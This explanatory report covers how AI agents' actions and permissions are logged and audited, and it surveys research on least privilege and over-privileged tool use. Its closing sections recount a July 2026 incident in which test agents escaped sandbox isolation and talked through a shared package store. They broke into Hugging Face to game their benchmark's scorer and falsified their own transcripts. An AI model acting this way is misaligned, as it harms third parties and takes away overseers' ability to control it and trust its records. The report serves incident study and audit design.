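Logs can also omit how a task was delegated. *Auditable Agents* describes one agent handing a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. A log might record the second agent's call without showing who began the task or how the add-on was chosen. According to the paper, Aegis has the same limit. Its records identify the agent that made a call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call.

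### Checking the agent's account against other records

Once records are joined, a company can look for disagreements between them. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, designed a system around this comparison. The agent fills in an Agent Execution Record, which gives its reason for each step, the tool calls it made and what it concluded. Meanwhile, three interceptors record its activity independently:

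- a wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response;
- a trap in the command shell logs each command before it runs;
- a background program logs files created, changed or deleted in the agent's working folders.

The agent can read these logs but can't change them. After the run, a program called a reconciler looks for calls that appear in only one of the two accounts and for calls whose details differ. In the paper's example, an agent reports searching the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn. The reconciler combines such checks into a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Separate parts of the score cover calls that the agent reported but didn't make and calls that it made but didn't report.

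In the invented run, the trap would log `sh usage.sh`, and the file watcher would log `usage.csv`. The watcher's entries contain a path and a time but apparently no process, so someone would have to match the file to the script by time. None of the interceptors monitors the network directly, so the outside contact would appear only if the script made it with a command that the trap logged. If the script started a Python program that opened the connection itself, the trap would log the Python command but not the connection.

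Vispute and Kadam describe how they plan to measure fidelity but report no scores yet, so we don't know how often agents' accounts would pass the comparison or how many mismatches would come from faults in the interceptors. The score also covers only actions, so an agent could name the right region and still invent its reason for searching there.

### Enforcement without a record

A program that controls access doesn't necessarily record its decisions. In Solace's platform, audit logging is on by default, but an operator can switch it off for any component. According to the documentation, access rules then still apply, "but nothing is recorded", apart from an operational message that audit logging is disabled. If the company in the invented run controlled deletion through a component with audit logging off, the component would still refuse the request, but no audit entry would show the attempt.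 An auditor who found no refusals would need to check whether audit logging had been on.

The audit log can miss permission decisions even when it is switched on. The platform logs a refused tool request at the level "warning" and a permitted one at "debug", which many systems discard to save space. Audit entries have no separate threshold, so a component set to drop debug messages would keep the records of refusals but lose those of permitted requests. It would still log that a tool had run, but not the decision that allowed it. The audit log never includes the tool's arguments.

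Elastic made a similar choice. Some of Cursor's hooks pause the agent until the hook program responds, and Elastic's script returns "allow" before it tries to write a log entry. If the disk is full, the developer isn't delayed, but the action goes unrecorded. Cursor also lets the action proceed by default if the hook program crashes before responding. Elastic argues that engineers would remove a tool that slowed them down, and that a log with some missing entries is better than none. It still recommends measuring how often the hooks fail.

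Cursor has a setting, `failClosed`, that blocks the action if the hook program fails. This would close only part of the gap for Elastic's script, which could return "allow" and then fail to write its entry, after the action already has permission. A company that needs an entry for every action would have to make the script write the entry before it returns "allow". A crash between the two steps would then leave an entry for an action that may never have run. That error is better for an audit, since an investigator can check a doubtful entry against the service's records but has no reason to look for a missing one.

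Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, tied the record to the decision itself. Their system requires a signed token for each tool call, much like the unforgeable ticket in Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of a capability. The process has four steps:

1. The agent asks to use a tool and declares a purpose.
2. A policy engine checks the request, including whether the purpose is permitted and whether sensitive arguments, such as a payee, come from a trusted source.
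3. If the request passes, the branch of code that approves it also creates the audit record, and the engine puts the record's identifier into the token before signing it. If the request fails, the engine records the agent, the capability and the reason, and issues no token.
4. A gateway checks the token and forwards the call to the tool.

The decision and the record come from the same branch and use the same values. There is therefore no separate logging call for a developer to forget, and the record can't describe a different request from the one the engine decided. The identifier also partly solves the joining problem, since an auditor with the token can go straight to the decision behind it.

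The evaluation mostly concerns security. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points across two benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance. Each enforcement step took under 0.2 milliseconds, which isn't comparable with Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds because that figure covered a full round trip to a separate service.

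Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say the audit log covers tokens issued, denied, delegated and revoked, but they didn't measure how complete it was. An issued token shows that the agent had permission to try a tool, but not whether the tool then succeeded. They also assume that an attacker can't bypass the gateway. In the invented run, the agent would need a token to start the script, but the script could write its file and contact the outside host without another token.

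## Comparing granted permissions with used ones

A company that knows which capabilities its agent used can easily compare them with the ones it granted and withdraw any that went unused. However, the records of granted and used capabilities may both be incomplete, and the agent may still need some of the capabilities it hasn't used.

Excess permissions appear to be widespread. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that identities (the accounts of people and programs) across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories) had more permissions than they needed. The 1% figure measures use, so it doesn't show that the other 99% were unnecessary.

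In one example, a coding assistant with a common type of GitHub access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

### The audit procedure

A permission audit has five steps:

1. List the capabilities that the company granted, including any that the agent has through the accounts its tools use.
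2. Extract from the log the capabilities that the agent exercised in a stated period. List refused and unconfirmed attempts separately.
3. Subtract. If *G* is the set of granted capabilities and *E* the set of exercised ones, the remainder is *G* \ *E*.
4. Review each capability in the remainder. Ask whether the log would have recorded a use, how many runs it covers, and whether any expected task needs the capability.
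5. Remove the capability, keep it or narrow it, and write down the reason.

A list of granted permissions can reveal a problem even without a record of which ones were used. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that helped a financial firm check its customers' identities. Its tools used broad service accounts because the firm's access system couldn't tie a credential to a single agent's task. The audit found that the agent could do more than an individual case required, and that the firm's access review didn't justify the excess. It found no abuse of any tool. A better log of the agent's actions wouldn't have resolved the finding, which concerned the permissions the agent held.

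The review also has to consider the granted capabilities together, because checking them one at a time can miss risks that come from combinations, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns. Reading customer records and contacting outside hosts may each be reasonable, but an agent that can do both can send customer data out of the company. The paper also notes that an agent without access to sensitive data may have the authority to approve someone else's access to it.

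### Two audits of the invented run

Suppose an auditor reviews the invented run twice, first with the log of tool names and then with the full log. In the first audit, a capability counts as used if its tool completed a call, so both kinds of mail count as used even though only one message was sent. In both audits, the auditor finds no reason to keep any unused capability.

| Capability | Audit with tool names | Audit with the full log | Error caused by tool names |
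|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | keep | keep | none |
| Read invoices | remove | remove | none |
| Run shell commands | keep | keep | none |
| Write files | remove | keep | wrong removal |
| Fetch from the web | remove | keep | wrong removal |
| Send mail inside the company | keep | remove | wrong retention |
| Send mail outside the company | keep | keep | none |
| Delete customer records | remove | remove | none |

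The tool-name audit removes four capabilities, two of which the agent had used, and keeps one that it hadn't used. The audit's result for the invoices is correct only by luck, because the script could have opened an invoice without the audit detecting it.

The effect depends on how the company removes the permissions. If it withdraws only the web tool, a script can still reach the outside host through the shell's account, and the company will wrongly believe it has blocked that access. If it also blocks the account's network access, the script may fail on the next run.

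Wrongly keeping the permission is fairly harmless here, since it only lets the agent write to colleagues. But if the agent had written only to colleagues, the same mistake would have left it able to send mail to anyone.

The full log correctly shows which of the eight capabilities the agent used, but limiting the agent to those would still leave it with more than the two the task needs. One of those two, reading customer records, is too broad because it also let the agent read B's record.

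The company can deal with B's record by narrowing the capability. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for applying least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. A limit on arguments would let the agent read only the record of the customer named in its task. An auditor could recommend that limit only if the log included record numbers.

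### What zero recorded uses can show

One run is very little evidence about what an agent will need. If the logs of 300 runs record no use of a capability, the upper limit on how often the agent uses it depends on the number of runs and the quality of the logs.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent uses the capability in a given run, and *d* the probability that the log records the use if it happens. The chance that a run produces a recorded use is then *pd*, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *pd*. If the *n* runs are independent and have the same *p* and *d*, the probability of no recorded uses at all is

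(1 − *pd*)ⁿ

To get an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, find the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *pd*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *pd*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *pd* is small, ln(1 − *pd*) is close to −*pd*, so *npd* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≤ 3/(*nd*), approximately.

If the true rate were higher than this, a log with no recorded uses would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

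| Chance that the log records a use | Upper limit on the rate of use after 300 runs |
|---|---|
| *d* = 1 | 1% of runs |
| *d* = 0.4 | 2.5% of runs |
| *d* = 0 | no limit |

If *d* = 0, the log will contain no uses of the capability, whether the agent used it in every run or in none. This can easily happen when the log records only tool names. For example, if the agent reaches the web only through scripts, such a log will contain no web contacts after 300 runs or 300,000.

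The company therefore needs an estimate of *d*. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends testing a log's completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write. If network equipment records 50 outside contacts by the agent and the agent's log contains 20 of them, *d* is about 0.4 for that capability. When neither record shows any use, there is nothing to compare, so the company can instead make test calls by each route it knows about and check which calls appear in the log, though this won't reveal a route that nobody thought to test.

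A rate of 1% would still mean about ten uses in the next 1,000 runs. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 runs with a perfect log, or 7,500 with *d* = 0.4.

The runs must also resemble the future runs that the company cares about. If all 300 were in July, none included year-end accounts, so *n* is zero for that work. A rarely needed capability may also go unused by chance. If the agent needs it in one run out of 400, there is a 47% chance that 300 perfectly logged runs will contain no use of it.

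### Last-accessed data in cloud services

Cloud administrators have had to compare granted permissions with used ones for years. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provides "last accessed" information at two levels of detail to help them find and remove unused permissions. In its oldest regions, the records go back to 2015.

| | By service | By action |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | the last attempt to access a service, such as file storage | the last attempt to use a particular management action, such as creating a storage area |
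| Period covered | at least 400 days in most regions | since April 2020, April 2021 or May 2023, depending on the service, and later in some regions |
| What it omits | which action the account tried | reading and writing data, and some management actions |

One of the omitted management actions is `iam:PassRole`, which lets an account assign a role, with all its permissions, to an AWS service. An auditor who treated its absence as evidence of disuse could overlook the use of a powerful permission or remove one that other work depends on.

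The service-level data includes refused attempts as well as successful ones, so the attempted deletion in the invented run would count as access, and an auditor might keep a permission that had never worked. AWS tells administrators to check CloudTrail, its log of requests to its services, to see whether a request succeeded.

But by default, CloudTrail doesn't record "data events", which are operations on or within a resource. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers must choose to log them and pay extra. Data events include reading, writing or deleting a stored file, running a function and publishing a message. They also include operations on several of AWS's services for agents, such as a tool gateway, a browser and a code interpreter. A company that runs an agent on AWS with default logging could therefore have no CloudTrail entries for the agent's use of those tools.

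Suppose the company in the example kept each customer record as a file in S3, AWS's storage service. By default, CloudTrail would record neither the read of B's record nor the attempted deletion. The action-level data would also omit both. The service-level data would show only that the agent's account had tried to access S3. AWS's *WKLD.07* therefore advises customers to turn on data events for any S3 storage that holds sensitive or business-critical data.

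The list of grants can also be incomplete. An account's last-accessed report covers services allowed by policies attached to the account or its groups. It leaves out access granted by a policy attached to the resource itself, so it might not show that an agent has permission to read a file.

AWS's *View last accessed information for IAM* warns customers not to decide on permissions "based solely on the absence of tracking information". An action may be missing because AWS doesn't track it, which is the *d* = 0 case. "Not accessed in the tracking period" is better evidence, because AWS tracked the action and recorded no use. Since July 2025, AWS has published machine-readable lists of the actions it tracks, so an audit program can separate the two cases.

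In an example on the AWS security blog, an administrator reviews a role's permissions 12 days after AWS began tracking the relevant actions and finds many with no recorded use. The post suggests waiting for 30 or 90 days of data if the work requires it. Even 90 days of data could miss a task that the agent performs once a year.

### Unused permissions that the agent needs

Some permissions are worth keeping for emergencies. An agent that maintains a database may go years without restoring a backup. If the company removes that permission because the log shows no use, the agent won't be able to restore the database if it fails. Before removing such a permission, the reviewer should consider what would happen without it, how quickly someone could grant it again, and how much damage the agent could do if it kept it.

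The company can also grant permissions temporarily. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent holds a small set of permissions and can borrow others within limits its owner sets. Each loan expires automatically and uses part of a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions and repeated requests use more of the budget, and persistent demand prompts the owner to consider a permanent change.

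The paper proposes a design but does not establish how well it would work. The design aims to avoid asking a person about every extra permission, because people may approve almost all of them. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but it suggests that asking people for frequent approval would block very little.

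### Used permissions that the agent doesn't need

The opposite mistake is to keep a permission because the agent used it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that what a task requires depends on the plan the agent chooses. Let *A*(*π*) be the permissions that plan *π* requires, and Π the set of plans that would complete the task well enough. An audit of one run compares the grant *G* with *A*(*π*) for the chosen plan. The two can match exactly even when another plan in Π requires far less access.

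An auditor who had only the log of the first hypothetical run would see a shell command, a file write and an outside contact that all seemed to be part of the task. The auditor couldn't tell from that log that the simpler plan used in the repeat run would have worked.

Agents do choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, which has 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The researchers made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

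Six of the 11 models chose a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Failures made this choice much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only five scenarios, but in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

These rates depend on a strict definition. After two tools have failed, the agent has no guarantee that the third will work, so trying something else isn't always unreasonable. In a real system, the lower-privilege tools might also be unable to do the job, which the researchers deliberately ruled out. The results still show a problem for audits based on use. If an agent successfully uses an administrator's tool after a few connection errors, an audit that removes only unused permissions would keep that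 tool. To question the agent's choice, an auditor needs a record of the failed calls and the other tools available.

One remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Adding each tool's privilege class and cost to its description reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, however, the privilege information mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the agent had tried the others. It worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best case, the agent completed 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

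### Testing need by removing an action

A more direct test of whether an action was necessary is to remove it and run the task again. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that users install to give an agent new abilities. One skill tracks periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, it should read the local records and draw the graph. The skill also tells the agent to collect details about the computer, including its command history, and send them to an outside recipient.

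The same action may be proper for one request and excessive for another. Sending a report to an outside service is fine if the user asked for that, but not if the user wanted a local summary. Wu and colleagues therefore judge each sensitive action against a particular request. An action is over-privileged if it fails either of two conditions:

- the request authorises the action, including the data it uses and where it sends them;
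- the task depends on the action, so that removing it would stop the agent from completing the task.

SkillScope first looks for actions that don't seem to fit a skill's stated purpose. It then generates requests that the skill could plausibly receive and tests the suspicious actions against them. Among 68,312 usable skills in public marketplaces, it found 8,328 with suspicious actions and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. This is the share of skills that overstepped on at least one generated request, so it doesn't measure how often they overstep in ordinary use.

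On 200 skills that people had labelled, half of them over-privileged, SkillScope had an F1 score of 94.53%. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, with recall *R*, the share of deserving items that receive one:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Wu and colleagues then changed the skills so that the excessive actions ran only when a request called for them. This reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task they tested.

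In the invented run, the company could repeat the task with the script disabled. If A still received a correct summary, the script, its file and its outside contact were unnecessary. But if the agent obtained A's figures in two ways, each would look unnecessary when disabled alone, even though disabling both would break the task. A precaution such as a backup would also look unnecessary in every run where nothing went wrong.

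### Finding excess before the run

Removing actions and rerunning tasks takes time, and an agent may do harm before anyone has a log to audit, so it would be useful to recognise an excessive grant from the configuration alone. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this as part of a benchmark that separates the evidence available before, during and after a run. Before a run, an auditor has only the declared task or role and the list of capabilities. During the run, a partial trace might give early warning of a failure. Afterwards, the complete trace may show which step went wrong.

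The permission test has 1,187 configurations and uses only evidence from before the run. The auditor must flag the capabilities that each task or role doesn't need. Flagging every capability gives perfect recall and an F1 score of 0.601, because about 43% of the capabilities are labelled as excess. The best scanner built from fixed rules scored 0.654. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, scored 0.695 on the 1,182 configurations that it and the scanner both assessed, compared with 0.648 for the scanner.

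These are narrow margins over a method that would leave the agent unable to do anything. The scanner's F1 score and its recall of 0.910 imply a precision of about 51%, so nearly half of the capabilities it flagged were labeled necessary. A company that automatically removed every flagged capability would break many agents. F1 doesn't measure that harm, because it treats losing a vital capability the same as losing a trivial one.

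The overall scores also combine six sources that were labeled in different ways. For each source, the table compares the best method with flagging everything.

| Source | How the researchers obtained the labels | F1 for flagging everything | Best method's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents | agreement between two language models | 0.388 | 0.518 |
| n8n, a workflow product | agreement between two language models | 0.154 | 0.514 |
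| MCP servers, which offer tools to agents | agreement between two language models | 0.640 | 0.744 |
| InjecAgent, a security benchmark | relabelled lists of user and attacker tools | 0.750 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent | declared capabilities minus those used in a run | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Synthetic configurations | excess capabilities added on purpose | 0.763 | 0.972 |

The near-perfect score on InjecAgent means little because, as Zhao and colleagues found, its configurations always listed the necessary tool first. A rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest found all 510 excess capabilities with no false alarms, without using the tools' names or permissions. The researchers concluded that scores on this source reflected how they had built the data. They have similar doubts about the synthetic source, and the margin for MCP servers depends on one very large server.

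CrewAI and n8n provide better evidence that a method can do more than flag everything. However, the two models' labels agreed less on these than on the MCP servers, and no person has checked the labels, so a high score may partly reflect preferences that language models share.

The SWE-agent labels come from the same subtraction as the permission audit, and no method beat flagging everything on them. The methods may be poor, or the labels may depend on information that a configuration doesn't contain, since two runs of the same task may use different capabilities. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that not using a permission in one run is only a proxy for not needing it. *CatchBench* doesn't test whether an auditor given the finished trace can find excess permissions, so it doesn't show how much a better log would help.

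### Setting permissions for each task

A company could choose new permissions for each task instead of granting an agent permissions and removing the unused ones later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task, not to a persistent agent identity. Setting permissions by task was rarely practical for employees because someone would have had to change their access for each piece of work. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions.

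*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on invented tasks for a company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Each department had a fixed maximum set of permissions, called a role ceiling. A small language model read each task and predicted which permissions it needed. The agent received only the predicted permissions that were within the ceiling. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on another 100.

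The main measure was how much excess access each method removed compared with granting all 15 permissions for every task. High-risk permissions counted for three points, medium-risk ones for two and low-risk ones for one, for a total of 31 points per task. The role ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%.

The second figure overstates the benefit, because the measure also gives credit for removing permissions that the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. With both the ceilings and the model in place, 23% of the tasks lost at least one necessary permission. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that for use in a real company, fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a necessary permission and the model's average precision had to be at least 0.90. No tested setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model,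 removed necessary permissions less often at its standard setting, in 11% of tasks, but gave 42% of tasks at least one unnecessary permission.

All the tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a task description written to obtain extra access. With only 100 test tasks, small differences between the models may be due to chance. Noyan argues that much of the remaining error comes from permissions that are too broad. A single permission to read the database covers both harmless and sensitive records, so granting access to one also grants access to the other, whatever the model predicts.

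The architecture also has an observe-only mode, which logs a conflict for later review instead of blocking the task. A company could start in this mode and compare the predicted permissions with a capability-level log of each run. If the agent used a permission that the model would have withheld, a reviewer could check whether the prediction was wrong or the agent had gone beyond its task.

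## Incident investigations with incomplete records

Investigators usually arrive after an incident and have to work with whatever the systems recorded. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published an account based on different records.

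The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test ran in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found they could leave messages in Artifactory, a software package store the sandboxes shared. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used exposed passwords and software flaws to get into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

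| Record | Holder | What it showed | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the attacker's actions | Hugging Face | what the attacker did and which credentials it touched | which model or company was behind it |
| Security alerts | OpenAI | unusual activity in its research systems | any connection with Hugging Face |
| Message board | OpenAI | what agents told each other there | messages sent by other routes |
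| Agent transcripts | OpenAI | each agent's reasoning and tool calls | exact times, and some lost or disguised activity |

### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a check of which network services will respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

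On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator access. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or appreciate its significance, although responders had identified it eight days before the outage investigation.

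The monitoring tool recorded the activity and people correctly traced its source, but the information didn't reach anyone who treated it as a reason to stop, so more detailed logging would probably not have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

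OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the paged staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But it expanded that monitoring after the incident, so this is weaker evidence that the monitoring works than catching a new attack would be. An earlier page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run, which the staff on call in June did not do.

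### Matching two companies' records

Hugging Face detected the intrusion sooner. The first command ran on one of its workers on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and by Monday the company had noticed the intrusion and cut off access. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that a correlation between several signals revealed the attack.

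Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

The log was enough to reconstruct a timeline and separate real damage from decoys, but not to identify the attacker. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was responsible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this "the victim's view" and notes that OpenAI supplied the missing part five days later.

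Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face recovered these from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used. The count includes only actions that survived in those logs, so the true total could be higher.

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts. On 20 July, responders investigating that alert found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with a third company.

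Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. In its investigation, it had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same storage account. These matches connected the two cases 23 days after OpenAI's June alert, nine days after the first command ran at Hugging Face, and four days after the public disclosure.

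No run identifier passed from one company to the other, so linking their records depended on details that happened to appear in both. If the agents had used a different storage account for each step and left no credentials behind, the companies could have taken much longer to make the link, even with excellent logs.

### Transcripts shared in stages

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) comes from two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal research model behind most of the attack, so they depended on the data OpenAI gave them.

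| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, then about 285 | not yet known |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | a little over 90% |

The estimates came from comparing a copy of the message board with the transcripts, which contained each agent's reasoning and tool calls. The investigators picked messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. On the second visit, they found the writer of only three of 15 messages about the attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six, and its larger test put the share at roughly 30%.

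OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, it simply searched for any ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a specific action. They attributed another six to an agent in the collection without finding the exact action, and could not attribute the last one.

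With a sample of 100 messages, sampling error alone could put the true share of traceable messages anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The method also tests only activity that produced a message, so neither the search nor the sample would have found an attack on Hugging Face by an agent that didn't use the board.

The extra transcripts changed the findings by showing, on the investigators' third visit, that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. OpenAI had held that evidence throughout, so the investigators missed it on the first two visits because OpenAI had not shared the records.

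METR received free computing credits from OpenAI but no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says it noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access that the US transport accident investigator has. METR has also argued for broader inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and that METR accepts this could take weeks or months. That question was outside the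 scope of the July investigation.

### How the investigators counted the agents

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. That count comes from the simple search, which found 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public.

Counting the messages required more interpretation. The copy of the board held about 1.2 million relevant entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling them, METR counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and the unsorted entries probably held a few thousand more. Treating each entry as a message would have overstated the total by a factor of about 17.

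The count of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on a judgement about each agent's behaviour. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flag any agent that attacked Hugging Face or clearly tried to help, such as by searching the internet for exposed credentials. The count therefore includes agents that helped but may not have entered Hugging Face's systems. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

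METR calls its AI analysts "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified entries missed at least one case that the investigators had found by other means. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no specific lie but could not rule out that the model had misled them. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

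The published accounts also give different credential counts. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July. METR, describing what appears to be the same discovery, mentions two that worked.

### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. METR concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Downloading a private dataset could serve either purpose, so a log of actions can't show which purpose the agents had.

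METR could also examine the agents' motives because the transcripts included their reasoning. It found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and many agents had both motives, so Hugging Face's and METR's accounts are closer than they first appear.

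### Missing times and lost activity

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it didn't have enough time and computing power to reconstruct when each action happened. It did retrieve exact times for 20 actions, so at least some of the times were recorded outside the transcripts.

The investigators estimated when actions happened from times that sometimes appeared in the transcripts, for example when an agent ran a command that printed the date. If 10:00 appeared and later 10:10, they estimated that an action halfway between them in the transcript happened at 10:05. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But this test favoured stretches where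 known times were close together. The worst estimate was about nine hours out, which is enough to reverse the order of events.

Other activity was missing altogether because the agents' containers were sometimes reset to an earlier state, which also erased the latest part of the transcript. METR estimates that these resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. One agent found messages it had written before a reset and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. The messages survived because the board was stored outside the containers.

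Some transcripts also ended too early. In three cases, the investigators found messages that an agent had apparently sent between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after its transcript stopped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects, but doesn't know, that an outside process ended them. A closing entry in each transcript giving the reason for the stop would have shown whether this was the case.

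Investigators also had little evidence from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to the rebuilt Artifactory. The old message board did not carry over. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

### Entries that were false

Some agents tried to make it look as though they had solved their tasks properly by interfering with the system that carried out their tool calls. The transcript then showed a different command from the one that ran. In a test of the method, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of these false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

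All the examples of falsification the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to recognise. More skilful falsification would have been harder to detect, so they couldn't rule it out. They found no agent that had managed to change an older entry in its real transcript.

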